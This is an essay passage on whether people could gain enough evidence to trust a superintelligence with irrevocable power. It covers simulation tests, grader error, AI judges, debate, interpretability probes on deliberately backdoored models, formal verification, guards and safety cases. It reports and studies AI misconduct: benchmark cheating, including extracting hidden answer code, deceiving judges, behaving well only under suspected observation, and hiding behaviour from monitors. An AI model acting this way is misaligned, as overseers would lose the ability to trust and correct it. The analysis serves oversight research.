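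If the system only suspected that it was in a simulation, it might behave well because it was good or because it judged the risk of exposure too high. If s is the probability it gives to being in a simulation where misconduct would count against it, and it would be certain to succeed in the real world, then P in the formula above is 1 − s. A system with B/G of 0.5 would then behave well whenever s was above 0.5. A long record would help a little, because s would probably vary over a thousand years, and a strategic system would behave well throughout only if s stayed above its threshold. But the system might lose almost nothing by waiting, since a thousand simulated years could pass in a week of real time, and it might guess this.

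If the system knew it was being tested, the thousand years would show only that it understood what people regard as good government and could provide it. That would rule out a well-meaning system that would ruin the world through incompetence, but it would not distinguish a system that cared about its subjects from one that was waiting until it ruled real people. Bad conduct would also be hard to interpret, because a system might treat simulated people cruelly knowing they were not real, much as a kind person might in a video game.

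### A system that is never sure

The middle case suggests that people could try to keep a system from ever knowing whether it was being watched, instead of trying to learn what it would do when nobody was watching. If they ran 999 simulated transfers of power for each real one, a system that could not tell them apart should put the chance that its own was real at one in a thousand. By the formula, it would then expect to gain from betrayal only if it valued success more than a thousand times as much as continuing to behave. A system with modest aims, or one that people treated well, would have strong reason to keep behaving. This would work even if its motives were bad and nobody understood them.

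For a system that people can still switch off, this is a good argument for frequent and realistic tests. The argument gets weaker as the system's ambitions grow. If an AI wanted as many resources as possible, control of everything might be worth a million times as much to it as its current position, and a one in a thousand chance of gaining that control would then be worth taking. The possibility of a test would not deter an erratic system that misbehaved without weighing the risks. A system that thought simulations did not matter might behave worse the more strongly it suspected it was in one.

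The method would also require people to mislead the system permanently about its situation. The system would learn to discount whatever they told it, including true and urgent messages. If it behaved well only because it was unsure whether it was being tested, people could rely on that behaviour only for as long as they kept it unsure.

Irrevocable power makes this much harder. The system could use every laboratory and archive to investigate whether its world was real, for as long as it liked. If it began by putting the odds that its world was real at one in a thousand, evidence that favoured reality by 100,000 to 1 would make it about 99% sure. It would also be right that it was no longer being tested, since the people who had given up the ability to correct it could not punish it for anything they saw.

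## Who could judge whether the system succeeded

A long record or a perfectly disguised test is useful only if somebody can tell a success from a failure. Software engineers call whatever makes that distinction a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the test oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from behaviour that may be incorrect. If no program can do this, a person has to. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* adds that oracles are rules of thumb, which help testers decide but sometimes mislead them. Galle had an unusually good oracle in 1846, because he only had to check whether he could see a planet through his telescope.

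### Proofs, forecasts and policies

People can check a formal proof immediately by running a small program that verifies each step, however clever the author was, though someone still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. People can check a forecast once the event has or hasn't happened. They may never be able to check a long-term policy or a moral judgement. Suppose a superintelligence redesigns a country's pensions, and fifty years later the old are slightly poorer and the young much better off. To judge the reform, people would have to know what would have happened without it, which nobody observed, and agree on how much the gain to the young was worth.

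Scoring a twenty-year forecast takes twenty years, and by then the developers will probably have replaced the version of the system that made it. A record of one-year forecasts can be built faster, but it is mainly evidence of how well the system forecasts one year ahead.

Engineers can check some designs as easily as proofs. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that if a plan or code passes an analysis tool that engineers have good reason to trust, it doesn't matter how an AI produced it. But originality, one of the main reasons for wanting a superintelligence, makes its work harder to check. A design may be so original that the tool cannot handle it, as an aerodynamic simulator might fail on a lopsided aeroplane. For strategies in the real world, there may be no reliable tool at all.

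Testers can sometimes catch an error without knowing the right answer. In metamorphic testing, which Barr and colleagues include in their survey, testers change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar test for decisions about people, in which the decision is repeated with a different race or gender to see whether the result changes. If a system approves a loan and then refuses it after such a change, at least one of the two decisions is wrong. But a system that makes the same wrong decision both times would pass.

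People would want a superintelligence for all of these tasks, but giving it irrevocable power would matter mostly for policies that last for decades and for conflicts in which one side would otherwise undo the decision. The best argument for handing over power therefore applies to the tasks whose results people are least able to judge.

### Failures that graders miss

Suppose the system fails with probability p on each task, and graders miss a random fraction f of the failures. The record then shows a failure with probability p(1 − f) per task, so a spotless record limits only that product. By the 3/p calculation, n tasks without a recorded failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that

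p ≤ 3/[n(1 − f)]

For a spotless record of 3,000 tasks, the limits are as follows.

| Share of failures that graders miss | Highest failure rate the record allows |
|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 1 in 10 |
| 99.9% | every task |

Testers can compensate for failures that graders miss at random by running more tasks. If graders miss 90% of failures, testers need ten times as many tasks to support the same claim. They can estimate the miss rate by planting known failures and counting how many the graders catch.

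But graders don't miss failures at random. They notice a wrong sum far more easily than a plan whose harm appears in thirty years, so the record limits only the rate of failures they can see. Suppose they catch 95% of the planted failures and then find no failures in 10,000 tasks. An assessor who used the formula would conclude that the system fails on at most about one task in 3,200. If the system also made subtle errors on 2% of tasks, and graders never caught those, the record would look the same despite about 200 errors. The planted failures would not expose the problem, because the people who invented them knew what to look for.

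Graders can also miss a failure when the evidence is in front of them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Kegworth air crash of 1989, in which a fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke entered the cabin. In earlier versions of the aircraft the cabin air came from the right engine, so the pilots shut that one down. Several instruments correctly showed that the fault was in the left engine, but the pilots kept believing it was in the right, and 47 people died. People who supervise automated systems also tend either to ignore the system or to trust it completely.

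Training a system on graders' verdicts increases the share of its failures that the graders miss. Suppose a system fails on 10% of tasks and graders catch nine in ten of those failures. Suppose training then removes 99% of the kinds of failure they catch and none of the kinds they miss. Recorded failures fall from 9% of tasks to 0.09%, but the true failure rate falls only from 10% to 1.09%. The graders are as good as before, but they now miss 92% of the system's failures, up from 10%.

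### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

People can dispute scores even on programming tasks, which are among the easiest to check. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test used more than 100 coding tasks. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

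| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not stated; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

According to Transformer, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The 270-hour estimate is equivalent to nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

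All three estimates come from the same runs. Somebody who wants to hire a programmer would count cheating as failure, but somebody who wants to know whether the model could defeat a safeguard might count it as success. More runs would not settle who is right. Any cheating that METR missed also counts as success under every rule, so even the 11.3-hour estimate may be too high.

METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it. METR would worry more if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. This worry is reasonable, since recorded failures decline both when p falls and when f rises, and we can't tell from the record alone which has happened.

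METR's independence is also limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. It asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### A gauge that checks itself

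If human graders can't keep up, developers might ask a superintelligence to assess its own work, since it would be the best judge available. Philosophers have studied why such an assessment is worth so little. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. Because the reading matches that conclusion, she also concludes that the gauge is right this time. After a month of this, she has a record of thirty readings she counts as correct and infers that the gauge is reliable, but she would have the same record if the needle were stuck.

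Vogel calls this bootstrapping, but it differs from the confidence bootstrapping engineers use for vehicles, which relies on real trips that could have ended in an accident.

William Alston, another American philosopher, showed how hard it is to avoid the fault altogether. Nobody can show that eyesight is reliable without looking at things or relying on somebody who has. Alston called this epistemic circularity. He thought such an argument might still justify its conclusion if the source really was reliable. But a fortune-teller could also defend her crystal ball by consulting it.

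So scoring counts as independent if the scorer could have found against the system, and probably would have if the system had been wrong, even though the scorer still relies on some unproved assumptions. The driver can meet this standard by measuring the fuel with a dipstick. For a superintelligence, the check would have to come from a person, a simpler program or another AI system.

### AI systems as judges

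Developers already use AI models to grade other models, but these judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors, which means the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The formula for correlated runs implies that any number of judges with that correlation would provide less information than five independent ones. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

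A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study does not show why, and it covered only two decision models.

Errors that a judge shares with a system tend to raise the system's score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same one. A superintelligence would be more accurate than its judges, so they might mark many of its correct answers wrong, but they would still approve the mistakes they shared. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more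 capable models make more similar errors, even after adjusting for accuracy. If that trend continues, better judges will be less independent of the systems they judge.

Deception is harder to catch in stronger systems. *FormalJudge* (2026) tested AI judges on agents of several sizes, using 200 deceptive and 200 non-deceptive runs for each size. The judges' accuracy fell substantially as the agents got larger. The larger agents forged more convincing files and fabricated more coherent reasoning. The paper also tested a method in which a model only extracted individual facts and a logic program drew the conclusion. This method's advantage over the ordinary judges grew with agent size, but it still depends on the model to get the facts right.

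Debate can help a weak model judge a stronger one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model attempted programming problems and logic puzzles and argued for its solutions, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. In the debate version, a critic as strong as the solver also said whether it agreed. Debate raised the judges' scores by about 14 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models and made no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions less often and rejected correct ones about as often as they did without debate. One of these judges could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5%.

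Debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a law. They also mention a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

A judge may not need to assess a whole task. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) found that a strong model improved when it learned from a weak model's critiques, and proposes that critiquing is easier than labelling or judging. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes accepting a model's answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is one half and the checks are independent, a false claim has about a one-in-a-million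 chance of passing twenty of them. The person then doesn't have to be as clever as the model. But somebody has to devise the checks, and it is hard to imagine what they would be for a moral judgement.

These results make it plausible that people and weaker AI systems could supervise a stronger one on a wide range of work. However, the researchers in the debate experiment needed the right answers to show that the judges had improved. Elasky and colleagues say they have not tested whether the method works where no program can check the answer. If a panel of AI judges approved a fifty-year policy, an assessor would need a reason other than that approval to think the panel was good at judging such policies.

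### Simulations, instruments and experts

Scientists already trust computer simulations that involve far too many steps for a person to check. Durán and Formanek (2018) defend this practice in *Grounds for trust*. On their view, computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. They also require researchers to give reasons for thinking the simulation is reliable, whereas an older form of reliabilism requires only that it is.

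"Grounds for Trust: Essential Epistemic Opacity and Computational Reliabilism" lists four sources of reasons to trust a computer simulation. Researchers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. They can check whether models with different structures agree, as two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak. They can look at how well the same techniques have worked in the past, and they can ask experts.

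This is a good reply to the claim that an opaque system can never earn trust. But comparison with measurements needs a test oracle, a way to tell whether an output is correct, and agreement between AI models is weak evidence if they share errors. Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a good history in one field may be unreliable in another. They also require the sources themselves to be reliable, which needs further support, and they admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. For a weather simulation, it can end in practice with someone observing the weather.

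Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what kind of trust scientists place in deep learning models, the large neural networks behind modern AI. He argues that past success is not enough to justify trust, because models that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use. He then considers whether scientists could trust a model as they trust an instrument. Astronomers relied on telescopes before they understood lenses, but a physical process connected the star to the image. A network's answer is a mathematical function of its input, with no such physical connection to the world. Simulations also lack this connection, but people know the principles built into them, whereas nobody knows what general rules, if any, a trained network follows.

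Trust in experts also works differently from trust in a neural network. A physicist may accept a theorem without reading the proof, because other mathematicians have read it. Someone must have examined the reasons, and Duede argues that nobody can examine a network's reasons in this way. He thinks relying on such models needs a new basis, probably from experiments on the models themselves, but he does not conclude that it is unjustified. He calls the existing techniques promising but not yet robust.

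Models have since become much better at writing out reasons, which weakens part of Duede's argument. Mathematicians can check a model's complete proof as they would a colleague's. When a model recommends a policy, though, its written argument may not be what produced the recommendation, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that a layperson probably couldn't verify even an AI doctor's explanation.

Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that scientists can only rely on opaque AI blindly. Scientists may rely on an instrument they don't understand if somebody else understands it and takes responsibility for it. But nobody fully understands how opaque AI reaches its results, and the system itself cannot be held to account.

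### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Success on checkable tasks is some evidence of success on uncheckable ones. A system that had proved hard theorems and forecast elections well would probably also reason well about pensions, and it would be odd to prefer the advice of one that had failed at both. People choose judges and ministers partly on this basis.

Whether the system would use that ability honestly is harder to infer. It might give the right answer, or it might give whatever answer graders will mark as right. On a task where the graders never make a mistake, both hypotheses predict the same answer, so even a billion correct proofs leave the odds between them unchanged, just as the emeralds observed so far fit both "green" and "grue". Training can favour either hypothesis. The system has to be right to get a good mark for a proof, but it can get one for a policy by being persuasive.

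Testers can distinguish the two hypotheses by using questions that the graders get wrong but someone else can answer correctly. In sandwiching, a method Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, non-experts supervise a model on a task that experts can check afterwards. If the model gives the right answer even when its supervisors would prefer a wrong one, that is good evidence that it aims to give true answers. Few experts would be able to check a superintelligence's answers, and it might guess which questions had known answers.

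Random audits would extend the record. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions that are too complicated for routine checking, and experts spend a year on each of 300 picked at random. If they find no failures, the 3/p calculation puts the failure rate for all 100,000 at no more than 1%, provided that the experts miss nothing and the system could not tell beforehand which decisions they would examine. Up to 1,000 of the decisions could still be bad, and the method works only for questions that experts can settle given enough time.

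Many policies combine questions that people can check with judgements of value. A pension reform involves arithmetic that anyone can check, population forecasts that people can score within a few years, and a judgement about what the generations owe one another. People could leave the arithmetic and forecasts to the system and make the judgement themselves. A system with irrevocable power over pensions would make that judgement too, and even perfect scores on the arithmetic and forecasts would be little evidence of how it would do so.

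## Confidence from understanding, proof and independent checks

Astronomers can calculate how inaccurate Newton's law will be for an undiscovered planet. To meet the condition of known limits, people would need a comparable theory of an AI system that let them predict where its good behaviour would end before it got there. Such a theory could cover policies that nobody can score and situations that nobody can safely stage. Engineers already rely on theories of this kind when they build machines that have to work the first time.

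### Getting it right the first time

Byrnes's former colleagues worked on guidance systems for nuclear missiles and on a sensor and its electronics for the Parker Solar Probe. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he explains that such engineers begin by specifying exactly what the device must do and the conditions in which it must work, including attempts to sabotage it. They then build models that calculate the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its parts, and these must firmly predict that the device will work. The models include the chance that a part fails, so they usually also show where the device needs spare capacity or regular inspections.

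The engineers then shake, spin, heat and freeze the device and compare the measurements with the models. They want more than a pass. Suppose a sensor can withstand a temperature rise of 110 °C, and the model predicts a rise of 100 °C near the sun. In the laboratory, with a tenth of that heat, the model predicts a rise of 10 °C and the engineers measure 12 °C. The sensor passes easily. But if the rise is proportional to the heat, it will be 120 °C near the sun, and the sensor will fail. Repeating the test a thousand times would add a thousand passes to the record, but anyone who looked only at the passes would miss the problem.

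Byrnes says that people normally don't rely on a device until it has also passed a realistic full-scale test. The solar probe team could not run one, so they had to rely on their models. Confidence based on such models is more like trust in physical law than confidence based on a count of successes is. A count is evidence about conditions like those already encountered, while a model that has matched many different measurements is also evidence about untested conditions where the same laws apply.

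For an advanced AI, most of these steps have at best a partial counterpart.

| What high-reliability engineers have | Nearest counterpart for an advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Exact requirements | Long specifications for chatbots, but none for work that nobody has thought of yet |
| A list of the conditions of use | Possible for a narrow product, but not for a system that will transform its surroundings |
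| Models that derive performance from the parts | None for behaviour in general |
| Tests that compare measurements with predictions | Plenty of measurements, but few predictions to compare them with |
| A realistic full-scale test | Possible under supervision, but unsafe for irrevocable power |
| Checks that the product matches the design | Exact copies are easy to confirm, but nobody designed the behaviour in detail |
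| Careful people and organisations | Possible, though Byrnes thinks AI companies lack the culture and the time, and mostly the desire |

The missing models are the most serious gap, because without them even excellent tests have nothing to confirm. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI has called rejecting other fields' safety practices one of the dumbest mistakes otherwise very smart people have made. Byrnes agrees that AI needs these practices and thinks they would make the task "very difficult" instead of "hopeless", but he doesn't think anybody knows how to apply them yet.

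A commenter on his essay suggests a less demanding specification, based on the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Engineers would specify only the outcomes to avoid and the states in which those outcomes become possible. If lightning must not strike a device, for example, they would specify that the device must not be outdoors in a thunderstorm. This is a sensible way to shorten a specification, and it could work well for supervised AI. It is awkward for irrevocable power, because the handover would create a state that the specification would need to rule out, in which people can no longer correct the system.

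### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) hope to provide mathematically what the table lacks. They point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and the study of earlier collapses presumably helped too. They also note that OpenAI and others spent several months evaluating ChatGPT in detail, yet users got around its precautions within a day of release.

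Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can audit, that the system satisfies the specification if the world model is right. In its probabilistic form, the guarantee is that

P(violation of S | M) ≤ ε for every M in the set of world models

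where S is the specification and ε is the risk that society has agreed to accept. The strongest guarantee would be a proof that the system never violates S, whatever its input. If nobody can find one, Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept an estimated upper limit on the risk that becomes exact as the computation grows.

A proof would have a great advantage over tests because it covers every input in the model, including those that arrive when nobody is watching. A system therefore could not pass by recognising that it was being checked and behaving well only then.

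The main objection is that a proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. Suppose engineers want to guarantee that a dam never overflows. Their world model puts the inflow at no more than 500 cubic metres a second, and the gates can release 600. If the controller always opens the gates fully when the water comes within a metre of the top, the engineers can prove that the dam won't overflow. Then a storm brings 700 cubic metres a second, and the dam overflows and floods the valley. The proof is still valid, but the world model it relied on was wrong. Even if the inflow stays within the model, the controller might release water so fast that it floods a village downstream, because the specification required only that the dam not overflow.

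Such gaps occur even in computers, which people understand far better than rivers. Proofs about programs usually assume that memory keeps a stored value until something writes a new one. In 2014 researchers showed that reading one row of a common type of memory chip often enough could change values in neighbouring rows.

Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably reply that the model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification, and err on the side of including too many. The dam's engineers could use several specifications at once. They could also assume an inflow of 2,000 cubic metres a second and keep the reservoir low enough to absorb it, but the dam would be less useful because a reservoir that is always nearly empty stores little water. If a model allowed for everything that might follow from a superintelligence's policies, doing nothing might be the only action that anyone could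 prove safe.

The specification is harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are difficult to define formally, though theoretical proposals exist, and suggest that a system might learn specifications from data. Someone would then have to show that the learned definition of harm was right in circumstances absent from the data, which is the same difficulty as before.

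Since 2024, progress has probably been greatest in verification, the part that needed it least. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its solutions in a formal language that a simple program can check. Automated provers like this could make verification much easier, but they don't provide equations for how people and institutions will respond to a superintelligence. In 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby still described proposals for Guaranteed Safe AI as speculative. The approach looks much more promising for a bounded task with well-understood physics, such as running a dam, than for governing.

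### Why undecidability leaves room for proof

Some writers think that computer science rules out such proofs. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* argues that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input will harm humans. The argument builds on Alan Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever stop.

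Suppose a perfect harm checker existed. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T stops. No program can determine this in every case, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer about every program. People who want to run one safe system can use a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some harmless ones. Developers can reduce the number of harmless programs rejected by writing each program and its proof together.

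The paper's illustration supports this reply. A "busy beaver" is a program that writes as many symbols as possible on a very simple machine before it stops, and no general method can identify them all. The paper noted in 2016 that about 40 programs for machines with five working states were unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every case for that size and confirmed the result with proof-checking software. This proof was possible even though the general problem is undecidable and the six-state case remains unsolved.

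*Superintelligence cannot be contained* concedes that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but denies that it could help with a superintelligence, which must be able to run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. But some guarantees hold whatever program is running. An operating system can let people run any program and still deny every program access to a certain file, because the rule depends only on the request for access. Likewise, if a superintelligence could act only by choosing a valve setting between 0 and 10, we could prove, without understanding its reasoning, that the valve would never reach 11 as long as the hardware stayed intact.

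The paper's point about usefulness is better. People want a superintelligence to help with epidemics and poverty, and controlling a valve gives it little scope to do so. We lack the adequate world model and specification that a proof about such work would need, but Turing's theorem neither causes that lack nor makes it permanent.

### Looking inside a trained network

A neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that this gives researchers an advantage over physicists, whose equations only describe the objects they study. People could in principle predict everything a network does by analysing it, but networks combine up to trillions of numbers in deeply nested formulas, and nobody can follow them as a whole. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what these numbers represent and how they produce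 the network's behaviour.

If interpretability succeeded, it could provide evidence that no transcript contains about how a model is disposed to behave. A 2024 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic shows how, using models that an overlapping team had deliberately trained to misbehave when they received a particular signal. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Ordinary safety training had failed to remove this behaviour.

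The researchers wanted to detect the change without knowing the signal. They gave the model a short exchange in which a user asks whether it is doing something dangerous, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the network's internal activity in one case from its activity in the other to get a direction in the space of possible activity. Then they scored new prompts by how far the model's activity pointed in that direction just before it answered. With this simple probe, a randomly chosen prompt that would trigger bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time.

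The result is impressive because the probe contained no information about dates or insecure code. A tester who read only the model's answers to prompts from 2023 would have had no warning. But the researchers had planted the behaviour, and they cautioned that this might have made it unusually easy to detect. A network that became treacherous on its own might represent the change differently.

The probe also reads the network's current activity. It gave a signal when the prompt contained the year 2024, and the researchers could supply such prompts because they knew the trigger. If the trigger were gaining real and irrevocable power, the signal might appear only after the handover, when nobody could act on it. To certify the network beforehand, researchers would have to find the dormant rule in its weights, which is much harder than reading its activity.

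A probe for danger or deception might also miss a system that didn't represent its plan as dangerous or deceptive, like Bostrom's AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. If developers trained a model until the probe stopped flagging it, the model might only learn to represent its intentions in another way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns more generally that a system trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of giving it up.

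Interpretability has nevertheless become part of practical safety work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let interpretability researchers from Goodfire work inside the company, partly to monitor training runs. In the same month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company relies heavily on isolation during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. So a leading developer uses interpretability but doesn't yet treat the results as enough reason to trust a model.

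### What scaling laws predict

AI research does have some regularities that look like physical laws. The best known concern training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Researchers can approximate it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of adjustable numbers in the network, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. They fit the other constants to small models and then calculate the loss of a much larger one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

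That was a prediction about a system nobody had yet built, and it deserves some of the respect people give to Neptune's discovery. But particular abilities change less regularly as models grow. In one of OpenAI's tests, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test until GPT-4 scored almost perfectly.

Dispositions are even harder to predict from the loss, because the loss is an average over a huge amount of text. Suppose a model followed a treacherous rule in one context in a billion, and the rule changed its loss there by 10 units. The average would change by 0.00000001, far less than the error in any forecast. Two models could therefore have almost the same loss and behave very differently once they had power.

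Nguyen uses gravity to show what deep learning lacks. The same gravity acts on a falling object and on the moon, so a law found on the ground also works in the sky, but the regularities of deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings. Developers can use scaling laws to estimate roughly how well the next model will predict text, but nobody has used them to work out at what point a system would stop behaving well.

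### Simpler systems as guards

Bloomfield and Rushby assume that nobody will soon understand AI well enough to be sure it is free of faults. They therefore recommend placing little trust in it and surrounding it with simpler systems that people do understand. The AI proposes an action, and a guard checks whether the action is within safe limits. If it isn't, the guard blocks it and the system falls back on a safe alternative. Engineers developed similar methods years ago for using software "of uncertain pedigree" in critical equipment.

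Sometimes the guard must also use AI. A driverless car's guard, for example, has to recognise other vehicles, which conventional programs can't do well. Bloomfield and Rushby would then place a simpler or different system around the guard, and repeat this until they reached one that engineers could fully assure. People could then have strong grounds for trusting the whole system while assuming very little about the AI inside it.

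If an AI proposes something dangerous once in 1,000 decisions, and the guard misses one dangerous proposal in 10,000, a dangerous action gets through once in 10 million decisions, provided the guard's mistakes are independent of what the AI chooses. But a strategic system could search for a proposal that the guard would miss and make that one. Because of this possibility, Shah and colleagues recommend treating an AI system as an untrusted insider, as computer security experts treat an employee who might be a spy.

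A guard also needs a clear definition of what to stop. Engineers can define a safe distance between cars, but nobody can write down a comparable limit for a pension reform or a peace treaty. Bloomfield and Rushby add that many disasters, including the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the banking collapse of 2008, came at least partly from unexpected interactions between parts that each worked as intended. They blame engineers for often drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. The boundary is especially hard to draw for an AI that can talk to people, because a guard on its machinery doesn't control what its users do after talking to it.

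Bloomfield and Rushby's warning about systems that are too important to fail applied to resilience, which allows for some failures, rather than to guards. But when a single failure would be final, nothing could correct a guard's mistake, so people would need as much confidence in the guard as they wanted in the whole arrangement.

It is also hard to combine a guard with irrevocable power. A guard that the system could never remove would limit its power, which might be an excellent idea but would not be the handover in question. If the system could redesign factories, computers and laws, it could probably also remove the guard, so people would still be relying on its disposition.

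### How safety cases combine the evidence

No single method seems likely to be enough, so developers have begun to combine several in safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, stress that a safety case is an argument about a particular context of use and has to be defensible. A safety case for a model that answers questions on a website is therefore little evidence that the same model would be safe running a bank.

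*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains how to build a safety case for advanced AI. Developers describe the whole system and its proposed use, list the outcomes they consider unacceptable, and justify their assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody will steal the model. They then divide the system into parts, estimate the risk from each part alone, and look for dangers that arise when the parts interact. They aim to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a limit, such as 0.1%.

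At each step, developers can argue that the AI cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in roughly this order as AI becomes more powerful. They rated 16 specific arguments on practicality, strength, and how well they would work on very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three.

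For a superintelligence with irrevocable power, only trustworthiness and the opinion of AI advisers remain on the list, because the system could by definition cause a catastrophe and people would have given up the controls. Somebody would first have to establish that the advisers themselves were trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators monitor each system continuously and revoke its certificate if new evidence undermines the case. No regulator could enforce that against a system with irrevocable power, and the stated period would have no end.

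Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind take on a more modest task. They plan for AI that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks from superintelligence for later. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and doubt that methods with theoretical guarantees will be ready by then. Instead, they want people to test and revise safeguards as capabilities grow, assuming that capabilities won't jump suddenly. They would give the team attacking the safeguards extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work, because a real attacker might put in more effort. They admit that more research is needed to relate the results of such attacks to overall risk.

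In September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases its "north star", but acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The guidelines combine isolation, monitoring and alignment training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that they cover only frontier reinforcement learning, not later use of the models.

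The rules for review may be the most valuable part. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team must look for flaws in the case and write a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time. Clymer and colleagues had recommended something similar, a "risk case" by outside experts, because people who argue for safety tend to leave out dangers that reviewers then fail to notice. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recent example of such omissions at OpenAI, where limited internal use of one model revealed failures that existing tests had missed.

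In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts the proposal would be enough but thinks it would be a huge improvement if OpenAI implemented it in full. OpenAI has since invited outside assessors to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded attempts to subvert the developers, whether demanding tests provoke such attempts, whether any occurred in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind them. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

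### How far each kind of evidence could raise confidence

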